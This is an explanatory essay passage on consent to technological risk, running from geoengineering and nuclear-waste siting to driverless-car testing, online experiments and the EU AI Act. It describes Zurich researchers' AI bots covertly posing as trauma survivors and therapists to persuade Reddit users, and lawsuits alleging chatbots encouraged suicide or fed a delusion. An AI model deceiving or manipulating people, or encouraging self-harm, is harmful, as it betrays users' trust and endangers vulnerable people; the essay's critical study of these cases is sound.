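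Wong examines the problem through geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The effects would differ from place to place, and nobody could opt out. People would judge the proposal partly by their religious and moral views about nature and a good life, so it is hard to describe ideal choosers whom everyone would recognise as speaking for them.

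Wong also repeats a criticism associated with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that an agreement nobody made does not bind anybody. If it would be unreasonable to refuse a fair plan, its fairness justifies it, and the imagined agreement adds little. Likewise, a plan might meet Hansson's condition in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), that a risk be part of an equitable system that benefits the person exposed, without anyone having agreed to it.

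*The Ethics of Geoengineering*, a set of teaching notes on the philosopher Dale Jamieson, takes the opposing view that it would be wrong to change the climate of people in poor countries without their consent, even if they would benefit. It argues that any decision to go ahead must represent everyone in the world, but acknowledges that a suitable procedure would be very difficult to design.

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that others may override a refusal of solar geoengineering if those who refuse are the main contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. This might justify overriding a large polluter that blocked geoengineering meant to limit damage it had caused, but not a low-emitting country that fears losing its rains, or a child in the polluting country who has emitted almost nothing.

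### Representatives and willing hosts

In 1983 the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger proposed a substitute closer to medical practice. Engineers would publish the information a reasonable person would want, and a group representing people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk would consent on their behalf. The group's members would be real people who studied the proposal and could refuse it. They could also bargain over the design, which partly answers Hansson's complaint about finished proposals.

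A medical proxy acts for one patient, whose interests set the standard, whereas a population's representatives act for many people who may want opposite things. Two neighbours with the same exposure to a repository may disagree about it, perhaps because one needs a job and the other distrusts the operator. When people disagree in this way, whoever picks the representatives may also decide the result.

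Canada's search for a place to bury its used nuclear fuel came close to this model. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which nuclear power producers fund, began in 2010 by inviting communities to volunteer and promised to build only where it found willing hosts. By 2024 it had narrowed the search to two areas of Ontario.

| Community | Decision in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ignace, north-western Ontario | The council agreed in July, after a poll in which 77 per cent of participants were in favour |
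| South Bruce, southern Ontario | Voters agreed in October by 1,604 to 1,526, or 51.2 per cent |
| Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, north-western Ontario | Members voted in November to let the site studies proceed |

Later in November the organisation chose the north-western site. In the south, the Saugeen Ojibway Nation had not yet decided. A change of 40 votes would have reversed the result in South Bruce, so it is hard to describe the municipality as a single person who had agreed.

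The site is more than 40 kilometres from Ignace and outside its boundaries, so a host can be far from the hazard. Eagle Lake, another First Nation in the region, challenged the selection in court, arguing that the site was also on its territory. The organisation had to decide which communities counted as hosts before it could establish whether they were willing.

The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation said that its vote did not approve the repository. The project still has to pass a federal assessment and obtain licences, and the First Nation will also assess it under its own process. The organisation hopes to open the repository in the early 2040s. Approval in stages lets a community learn more and still refuse before the waste arrives, which a single vote would not. This resembles a volunteer's right to withdraw, except that the community has to exercise it together and cannot easily withdraw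 once the waste is underground.

### The mosquito vote in Florida

A majority vote gives everyone eligible an equal say and always produces an answer, but it is hard to decide who should be eligible. In August 2016, according to the O'Neill Institute, US regulators approved a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys. The company Oxitec had modified them to reduce the population of a species that spreads Zika. The local mosquito control district planned to release them in Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people. Many residents objected, so the district put the trial to two non-binding votes that November.

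According to Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*, 65 per cent of voters in Key Haven opposed the trial (419 to 224), but 58 per cent in Monroe County, which includes Key Haven, supported a trial (23,218 to 16,912).

There was some case for following either vote. Zika could spread throughout the county, so the whole county had an interest in a method that might stop it. But the trial would have taken place only in Key Haven, so most of the people who voted for it were approving an experiment in a neighborhood where they didn't live. The chairman of the mosquito board said that only two precincts in the county had voted against the trial, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*.

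One proposal is to weight votes by how much each voter has at stake. If the district had added the two results together, each Key Haven vote would have had to count about 33 times as much as a county vote to reverse the outcome. There is no obvious way to tell whether that is too much weight. Giving Key Haven a veto would be simpler, but if every neighbourhood had one, the county might have nowhere to test a method that most of its voters wanted.

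The ballot also let voters say only whether they favoured a trial in Key Haven, not whether they wanted a different site or more research first. ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016) quotes the question.

Most board members had said they would respect the voters' will, the Cayman Compass reports, but the two votes had produced conflicting results. The board approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two, but the company did not go ahead in Key Haven, which had voted no. In 2021 it released a newer strain on other islands in the Keys. The landowners who hosted the insects had given permission, but no new referendum was held for their neighbours.

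### People who cannot be asked

Key Haven was a minority concentrated in one part of its county, whereas the 1,526 people who voted no in South Bruce lived among those who voted yes. People who are outvoted on a road scheme might expect to win on something else later, which is one reason losing a vote can be fair. That reason is weak if the same people lose every time, as may happen to a poor district that receives one unwanted plant after another, and it fails if the risk kills them.

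Switzerland's current repository plan also affects foreigners. In 2022 Nagra, the organisation responsible for disposing of the country's radioactive waste, chose Nördlich Lägern, north of Zurich and a few kilometres from the German border. Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?* reports that 66 per cent of people surveyed across Switzerland would accept a deep repository, and that acceptance is also high in the chosen region. Nagra, which commissioned the survey, had an interest in the result. Swiss citizens may be able to vote on the project in a national referendum. Germans across the border can take part in the regional consultations, but neither they nor foreigners living in Switzerland could vote in the referendum.

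The cantons no longer have a veto either. Voters in Nidwalden, the canton that contains Wolfenschiessen, rejected the earlier repository in 1995 and an exploratory tunnel in 2002. Parliament then changed the law so that no single canton could block a repository, which moved the decision to a larger population, most of whom live far from the site.

Children can at least gain a say as they grow up. A child who was eight when Ignace voted will be in their mid-twenties when the first waste is due to arrive, and could by then be campaigning against it. Parents may vote with their children in mind, but they can also vote in the hope of a new hospital or a job, and nobody checks whether they acted as proper proxies for their children.

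Nobody can ask future people for their consent. Swiss planners aim to isolate the most dangerous waste for about a million years, or some 40,000 generations. Requiring consent from those generations would forbid both burying the waste and leaving it where it is. Both countries plan to monitor their repositories and keep the waste retrievable for a time, so that a later generation could change the decision. But retrieval would be expensive, and people 10,000 years from now may not know the waste is there.

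### What collective authorisation adds

Collective authorisation is the approval of a risk by a vote, a representative body or a government on behalf of those exposed. Unlike individual consent, it can settle a question that needs one answer for everybody when people disagree. It can also force a developer to explain itself in public, let a community refuse, and identify officials whom voters can remove if they were careless. A company that decides for itself that the benefits are large enough provides none of these safeguards.

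People disagree about which procedures can authorize a risk to a whole population. According to Wong, those who believe in participatory democracy tend to want explicit consent from everyone affected, while supporters of representative democracy may accept a decision by legitimate institutions. The disagreement is most serious for global risks, since no parliament represents everyone on Earth.

Wong also separates the legitimacy of a decision from the moral justification still owed to each person it endangers. A patient who consents to an operation and suffers a disclosed side effect has little complaint against a careful surgeon. But if mosquitoes had harmed a Key Haven resident who voted no, that resident could have accepted the county's right to decide and still demanded compensation. The resident could also have asked why the district had not chosen a safer site, and citing a majority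 of 6,306 would not have answered that question. Democratic approval is therefore only one of the conditions that the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel sets for introducing a technology whose effects are still unknown.

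## New technology as an experiment on society

People can learn some effects of a technology only by introducing it. Around 1930, manufacturers began filling refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that did not burn and did not seem to harm people. In 1974 two chemists worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Testing refrigerators could not have revealed this damage, which took decades of use around the world to cause.

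In 1983, Martin and Schinzinger described engineering as an experiment on society, and they wanted representatives to consent on the public's behalf. The German sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer wrote in 1994 about "real-world experiments" with technologies whose risks are unpredictable. Van de Poel develops the idea in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), where he calls the introduction of a technology a social experiment if its effects are still largely unknown, so that society learns them by living with it.

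On this view, Google's computerised glasses were an experiment, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not, because engineers have long experience of such bridges. Nuclear power is partly experimental, because people have run reactors for decades but have hardly begun to store the waste, which must be stored for thousands of years.

A company that launches a product usually just wants to sell it, so one could object that the launch is not an experiment, because an experiment needs someone who is trying to find something out. Van de Poel accepts that a social experiment may have no single experimenter. He argues that the people exposed face unknown effects whether or not anyone is trying to learn from the launch, and that society can choose whether to watch for those effects or discover them by accident. Calling a launch an experiment raises the question of what the people exposed are owed,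 but it does not show that the launch is wrong.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it easily. When chemists discovered the danger of CFCs, companies were already using them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. Governments took another 13 years to agree to cut production, even though substitutes were possible.

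One response is to predict a technology's effects better. Van de Poel thinks this is worthwhile, but that it will never prevent all surprises and can draw attention away from ordinary problems and towards dramatic, unlikely scenarios. He prefers introducing a technology gradually, watching what happens and correcting mistakes. This approach follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who favoured small social reforms over revolutions, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought planners usually know too little to do better than "muddle through".

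Introducing a technology in small steps helps only if the harm appears while the steps are still small. A ten-year trial of CFCs in one city would have found nothing wrong. A trial without deaths would also be weak evidence about a shared-fate risk, as with the housework technology. Gradual introduction therefore works much better for independent risks.

### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel used the ethics of medical research to decide when a social experiment is acceptable. He sorted the articles of the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and part of the Common Rule under four principles, adapted them to technology, and arrived at 16 conditions.

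| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits remains<br>2. Someone monitors the effects while respecting privacy<br>3. Those in charge are able and willing to change or stop the experiment<br>4. They contain the risks as far as is reasonable<br>5. They expand it deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more<br>6. They keep it flexible and avoid locking society into the technology<br>7. It does not undermine society's ability to recover from surprises |
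| Doing good | 8. It is reasonable to expect benefits to society<br>9. It is clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. The people exposed are informed<br>11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment<br>12. The people exposed can influence how it starts, runs and ends<br>13. They can withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people are left out, get extra protection or benefit particularly<br>15. Hazards and benefits are fairly shared<br>16. Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated |

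Medical codes require a study's benefits to justify its risks. Van de Poel requires only that people can reasonably expect some benefit, because nobody can weigh effects that are still unknown. Almost any developer could meet that condition, so most of the protection has to come from his other conditions, especially the ability to stop the experiment.

The conditions can also conflict. Starting in one place limits the harm, but the people there bear all the risk while everyone else benefits from what is learned. Key Haven's residents might have made this objection to the mosquitoes. Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, and he expects people to revise the list with experience. This makes the framework adaptable, but two people could accept all 16 conditions and still disagree about whether an experiment should go ahead.

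### What replaces individual consent

Van de Poel drops the requirement of individual consent partly because one person could veto a project, and because developers often cannot identify everyone a technology will affect. He also doubts Martin and Schinzinger's substitute, consent through representatives. If all the representatives must agree, one can still block a project, and if a majority is enough, it is unclear whether the result is still consent. The information a rational person would want may also not exist yet.

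In conditions 10 to 13, several safeguards together serve the purpose of consent. The people exposed are told about the experiment, a legitimate body approves it, and anyone who dislikes it can try to change it or leave. The chance to influence the design also answers Hansson's complaint that consent comes too late. Van de Poel adds the conditions on justice so that a majority cannot simply sacrifice a minority.

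These safeguards work well for someone who buys an experimental smart speaker and can unplug it, but they are much weaker for a risk to the whole population. Nobody can withdraw from a damaged ozone layer, so the most an objector can do is persuade society to stop. The other conditions still protect an objector who is outvoted, although one of them, compensation, is of little use to someone the experiment kills.

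### Experiments outside the laboratory

In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, the philosopher Joost Mollen (2024) points out that the rules for deliberately testing technology in streets and homes and on websites often depend on who runs the test. A university researcher may need an ethics committee's approval for an experiment that a company or a police force could run without outside approval.

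Mollen looks for a difference between academic and corporate tests that would justify this gap in review. Corporate tests are not always safer, they take place on the same streets and websites, and both kinds may have commercial or social goals. A scientist's professional role might carry special duties, but Mollen finds it hard to see why these should disappear when the scientist takes a job in industry. Academics can also avoid review by letting a corporate partner collect the data, which Mollen calls regulatory arbitrage.

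As Mollen admits, the argument could equally support relaxing the rules for universities, and there is little evidence that ethics review prevents harm. The case for extending review is strongest for dangerous tests, where the person who profits from the result should not decide whether to go ahead.

But companies could not simply adopt the medical rules. In *Prototype Ethics* (2025), Mollen argues that researchers cannot uphold informed consent and the right to withdraw in real-world tests without severely altering the tests. In a public place, they may not know who their subjects are. Such research also "couples" people's options. If a city tests mood-altering lights on a street full of bars, people cannot spend an evening there without also taking part in the test. They can refuse only by going somewhere else, which is a much larger sacrifice for someone who lives on the street than for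 a visitor.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to Uber, and an Uber employee was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The employee, whose job was similar to a test pilot's, survived the crash that killed a bystander.

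In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, concluded that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It also criticised Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and driver supervision, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Another factor was that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside crosswalks.

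The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking system. Millar and Heppner (2023) note in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* that Uber had switched it off, which the company said was to reduce erratic behaviour. A research chief at an American road safety institute thought the system might have prevented the death.

Uber's test failed several of van de Poel's conditions. The company had not contained the risk as far as was reasonable, since it had disabled a safeguard that ordinary drivers of the same car had. It had also assigned responsibility poorly, relying on one person to catch the software's mistakes after recently reducing each car's crew from two to one. Prosecutors charged that person, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber.

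The test had some democratic approval, because Arizona's elected governor had invited companies to test there. Uber had moved cars to the state after California revoked their registrations because the company had no testing permit. But a governor's invitation is weak authorisation if the state does little to supervise the tests. Herzberg had no practical way to withdraw except by staying off the roads.

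Millar and Heppner would have developers follow three rules borrowed from medicine: tell people they are part of a test, keep existing safeguards working, and report harm so that others can decide whether to stop the test. The first rule is the least useful for pedestrians. A driver who switches on software that the carmaker calls "beta", as Tesla did for years, might accept its dangers after a proper warning, but a warning sign would not have given Herzberg a way to refuse. The second rule might have saved her life, and Uber could have followed it without asking anyone's permission.

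### The record since then

Pedestrians have a weaker complaint against a driverless car if it endangers them less than the human driver it replaces. In 2025 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. Its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

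This is good evidence about injuries but not about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to cause fewer than one over the distance Waymo studied. An average also hides mistakes that a careful person would not make. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, and in January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in California, causing minor injuries. The recall shows how a company can change an experiment when problems appear, but schoolchildren, who should have had extra protection, were at risk while Waymo learned.

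The United States has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, though regulators narrowed the requirement in June 2025. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Companies that want to run taxi-like services there also need the consent of local licensing authorities, so each area has some say, though individual pedestrians cannot block a service.

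Waymo's record does not justify Uber's test in hindsight, because Uber had no comparable evidence in 2018. A better defence of early testing is that human drivers kill more than 7,000 pedestrians a year in the United States, so delaying a safer technology also leads to deaths. This is a strong reason to test on public roads at some point, but it does not justify testing with the emergency brakes switched off.

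### The A/B illusion

The American bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks people are too suspicious of experiments. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, she imagines a chief executive who wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them how much their colleagues save. Meyer thinks the executive is free to send everyone either the usual letter or the new one. The executive could find out which works better by sending each letter to half of the employees, but Meyer reports that some chief executives fear that employees would be outraged at being experimented on without consent.

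Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to be more suspicious of a test comparing two policies than of an untested policy imposed on everyone. The name comes from the A/B tests companies use to compare two versions of a product. If an employer tests a new letter by sending it to half the staff and another letter to the rest, the employees have not consented to the test. But they would not have consented to the new letter if everyone got it either, and it might leave them worse off without anyone noticing. If both letters are acceptable for everyone, it is hard to see how sending each to half the staff could wrong anybody.

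This objection is serious for ethical rules that cover only deliberate tests, but less so for van de Poel. He and Meyer agree that imposing something untested on everybody is itself a kind of experiment, and van de Poel's conditions would apply to it. A controlled test may meet those conditions better than imposing the policy on everyone, since it exposes fewer people to a bad policy and makes the harm easier to detect.

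Meyer limits the argument to low-risk tests in which asking for consent would spoil the results and the subjects belong to the group that will benefit. The argument therefore does not excuse Uber's test, which was dangerous. The test also did not compare two acceptable policies, because most people would not have accepted putting Uber's 2018 software in every car.

### Whether people really dislike experiments

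In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of the steps that prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that he had the steps printed on doctors' badges, others that he put them on posters, and others that he assigned patients at random to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

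In four of the studies, about 18 per cent of participants who read about an experiment complained in their comments that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a policy. Yet none of the descriptions mentioned consent. The results were similar when the participants were health workers.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2019). In their six studies, people accepted corporate experiments, even ones involving deception and unequal outcomes, as long as they accepted every policy being tested. If they rejected one of the policies, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself.

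The same three researchers explained the disagreement in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019) with an example about dessert. If 30 per cent of people cannot eat dairy and another 30 per cent cannot eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30 per cent. An experiment that randomly serves one or the other is unacceptable to 60 per cent, even if nobody objects to experiments themselves. Meyer and colleagues had asked each participant about only one option, so they could not tell whether different people objected to different policies.

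This could fully explain their result for driverless cars. When participants read about only one of two policies for designing the cars, 11.5 per cent objected to the first and 19 per cent to the second. Twenty-eight per cent objected to a test comparing the two. If few people objected to both policies, about 30 per cent would object to at least one.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues then asked 1,955 people to judge pairs of policies and a test comparing each pair. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the test below the policy they liked less, which the dessert example cannot explain. The exception was driverless cars, where 42 per cent ranked the test best of the three options. Across all five scenarios, about a quarter of participants objected to the test but to neither policy.

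In 2023, Nina Mazar and two colleagues replicated one of the original findings but got null or mixed results in six variations. They concluded that experiment aversion was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the variations changed too many things at once to show why the effect disappeared. The evidence suggests that some people dislike experiments as such, but that this depends heavily on the case and how the researchers describe it. It gives little reason to think that objections to driverless-car tests are based on an illusion.

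### Facebook's emotion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another, to find out whether emotions spread online. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negative ones, and the reverse happened in the other group. The effects were tiny, about one emotional word in a thousand. When the study appeared in 2014, many people were outraged.

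The researchers said that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. Accepting a general policy is not informed consent to the experiment, because users do not learn from it that the company will try to change their mood. Cornell University's review board decided that it did not need to review the experiment because Facebook had collected the data before the Cornell researchers became involved. Mollen does not accuse the researchers of evading review but points out that others could deliberately evade it in the same way.

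Meyer's argument is a partial defence of Facebook. The company was already choosing which posts people saw, without knowing how this affected them. Meyer thinks that if inconclusive evidence suggested the feed harmed users, Facebook would have been irresponsible not to investigate. But Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people objected to what Facebook did to the feeds, not to the fact that it ran an experiment. Hiding friends' good news would probably have been unpopular even if Facebook had done it to everyone.

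Both points can be right, because users had good reason to want the feed tested and also to resent how Facebook did it. Meyer herself thought the researchers should have sought an independent review and told users about the experiment afterwards. Neither step would have spoiled the results, and a reviewer might have asked whether any of the users chosen to see fewer cheerful posts had depression.

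### The secret bots on Reddit

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025 its moderators told its 3.8 million members that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly been posting AI-generated comments there for several months to see whether AI could change people's minds. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bots posted about 1,700 comments in 404 discussions. Some of the bots posed as rape survivors or therapists.

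The bots also used personal details, such as a user's age, ethnicity and politics, which the researchers had inferred from old posts. According to Notebookcheck, the moderators said that the university's ethics commission had approved an approach based on general values, not these personalised arguments. Reddit threatened legal action. The university opened an investigation and said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

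The A/B illusion does not justify the researchers' study. They were not choosing between two policies that they could properly have imposed on the forum, because the forum banned AI-generated comments. In an email quoted by eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking this rule but said the topic was so important that the study was crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They therefore knowingly broke the community's rule, as well as acting without its members' consent.

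A better defence is that anyone could be running such bots in secret, so society needs to know how persuasive they are. But van de Poel's first condition requires researchers to try other reasonable ways of finding out. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

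Researchers can also study covert persuasion over time without intruding on a forum. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. After eight weeks it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The experiment did not measure how well bots persuade when they pretend to be people, so it could not fully replace the Reddit study.

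Sen and colleagues compare such research to medical challenge trials, such as those for COVID-19. By that standard, the Zurich team should have asked for consent and protected third parties, such as people who read the bots' stories without replying. If asking each member was impractical, the team could have asked the moderators to approve a test and announce that some accounts would be bots for the next few months. Members who disliked the idea could then have stayed away. The moderators might have refused, and the announcement would have made people more suspicious and the results less realistic. Even so, the forum had the right to decide whether the knowledge was worth the deception.

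## Consent in the testing and release of AI systems

The Zurich researchers could at least have asked the forum's moderators about their plan first. A company that tests or releases an AI system usually has nobody comparable to ask, because the people at risk belong to no single community and some have never heard of the company. A few have signed a contract, many have clicked a box to accept terms, and others have not agreed to anything.

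### Testers, users, children and outsiders

Before releasing a model, companies hire people to try to get harmful responses from it, such as encouragement of an eating disorder. Like test pilots, these testers have agreed to the risk, are paid for the work and can quit. Their risk is having to read disturbing material. Nobody knows beforehand what the model will produce, but the company can tell testers that, as researchers tell volunteers that a new drug may have unknown effects.

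Adults who open a chatbot have also made a choice, but with less information. Most know that it makes mistakes, but few know when the company has changed the model or is giving different users different versions to compare the results. These users can decide for themselves and are usually free to refuse, so their consent fails mainly because companies disclose too little. Mary Gray argues in *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust* (2024) that researchers have probably "opted in" most people to some such experiment, whether or not they use AI tools.

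Children lack the capacity to accept a serious risk alone. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but a child can accept the terms without the parent knowing. An investigator enrolling a twelve-year-old in a drug trial could not rely on the child's statement that a parent had agreed.

AI systems also affect people who never use them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples people applying for a loan that an algorithm helps to decide and patients whose doctor uses an AI program to write notes. The patient may be able to ask the doctor to switch the program off, but the loan applicant may not know that the bank uses an algorithm and has not consented to its use.

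The people with the least connection to the company are those whose computers an AI agent might reach. An agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, often by operating other software. If it enters a stranger's network, that stranger is a bystander in the same sense as a household under a flight path, and neither the tester's contract nor the user's acceptance of the terms can waive the stranger's claim.

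### Terms of service and consent forms

A research consent form describes one study, but terms of service cover a user's whole relationship with a company, and the user's original acceptance may still stand after the company has replaced the product several times. US research rules provide for telling volunteers about important new findings that might make them want to leave the study, whereas chatbot users may learn of a new danger from the news.

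A consent form is not allowed to release researchers from liability for negligence. OpenAI's terms for American users in 2025 capped the company's liability at 100 dollars or what the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was greater. Unlike a consent form, which is supposed to protect the volunteer, the cap is meant to protect the company, though a court might refuse to enforce it after a serious injury.

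Requiring a consent form for every product would be absurd, and most uses of a chatbot are as ordinary as using a toaster. But a company could ask users whether they want to try an experimental version, and leave everyone else on the old one. Those who agreed would know they were taking part in a test and could go back at any time. This would cost far less than briefing each user individually, and would give users most of the information that a clear product label gives a buyer.

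### The chatbot lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, so the court did not have to decide whether the app had caused his death. By then Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

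Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI replied in November that it had not caused his death and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had broken its terms, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm.

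Whatever caused his death, OpenAI's appeal to its terms of use is a weak argument about consent. The company asks for a parent's permission because a 16-year-old's agreement is not enough. His lack of permission therefore means that nobody with the authority to accept the danger had done so, and it cannot show that he accepted it himself. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI had checked with a parent. The company introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after his death.

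Adults can also lose the capacity to consent, and they are especially likely to lose it in a suicidal crisis. Someone who accepted a chatbot's terms two years earlier, while healthy and looking for recipes, did not thereby agree to rely on it in a crisis. Under the *volenti* defence, a company would have to show that this person knew the nature and extent of the risk.

In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was conspiring against him. If that is true, his acceptance of ChatGPT's terms of use does not affect her claim, because she was not a party to them.

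### Why the Common Rule seldom applies

The US Common Rule requires informed consent for much of the research done in universities and hospitals, but it rarely covers a company's tests of its own product. It applies mainly to research that a federal agency conducts or funds, and AI companies generally pay for their own tests. It also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so if a company compares two versions of a chatbot only to decide which one to sell, the comparison may not count as research.

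Facebook's emotion study probably met that definition, since its results appeared in a scientific journal, but Facebook had paid for the experiment. A few consent requirements apply even without federal funding. The Food and Drug Administration requires consent in trials of medical products, which can include AI programs that diagnose disease. Maryland extends the federal standards to all research on people in the state. In 2014 the legal scholar James Grimmelmann argued that Facebook had broken the Maryland law.

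Extending the Common Rule to every company would give users only limited protection, because a review board could waive consent for many low-risk comparisons. The rule would also still leave out the loan applicant's family or the owner of a hacked computer. Gray similarly criticises the Belmont principles, on which the rule rests, for concerning dealings between a researcher and a participant. Even a company that followed them strictly might neglect the groups whose behaviour its model is meant to represent.

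### Informed consent under the EU AI Act

European law requires consent for some tests, whoever pays for them. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* covers temporary tests of "high-risk" systems in "real-world conditions", meaning outside a laboratory or simulation, before the systems go on the market. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Shortly before Article 60 took effect, legislators extended it to AI used in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is not usually classed as high-risk.

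The company must give the national authority a plan for the test, get it approved and, in most cases, register the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. The test may last up to six months and may be extended once, for up to six more. The people tested must give informed consent, except when the police are testing a system and asking for consent would make the test impossible. A test done without consent under this exception must not harm the people involved.

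The EU AI Act's *Article 61* sets out what the company has to tell them:

- the purpose of the test, how long it will last and any inconvenience
- their right to refuse, or to leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it
- how to have the system's decision reversed or disregarded
- the test's registration number and whom to contact

The company must record the consent with its date and give each person a copy. This is close to medical consent, but people also have the right to have a decision reversed, which is often impossible in medicine. A job applicant whom the software ranked last can ask the employer to ignore the ranking. But she may still consent only because she fears that she won't get the job if she refuses, and if she refused and was rejected, it would be hard for her to prove that her refusal was the reason.

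Article 61 protects "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate in the test. Bystanders therefore seem to have no right to refuse, just as under the Common Rule. The problem is greatest under Article 60a, which the European Union added in July 2026 to let member states allow tests of AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft. Article 60a keeps the consent condition, which does not seem to cover pedestrians, but drops the condition that the system's decisions be reversible, presumably because collisions can't be reversed.

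Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* confirms that date for the amended testing rules. But legislators postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, along with most of the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Those will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

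The timing gives companies an odd incentive to start selling a system rather than test it on people first. Until December 2027, a company that tests hiring software on real applicants has to ask for their consent, but a company that sells the software does not have to meet the high-risk duties. Systems on sale by then will mostly stay exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

Even when all of the Act's rules apply, ordinary release will not require anyone's informed consent. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, which reproduces the legislators' reasons, consent is one of the guarantees needed because of the possible consequences of testing for individuals. A released system can have the same consequences for many more people. One argument for treating release differently is that a released system will have passed an assessment, whereas a system under test has not.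 That justifies a lighter procedure, but patients still have to consent to an approved drug. The Act's transparency rules require that people be told when they are dealing with AI, which lets them be wary of it but not refuse it.

### The case for gradual release

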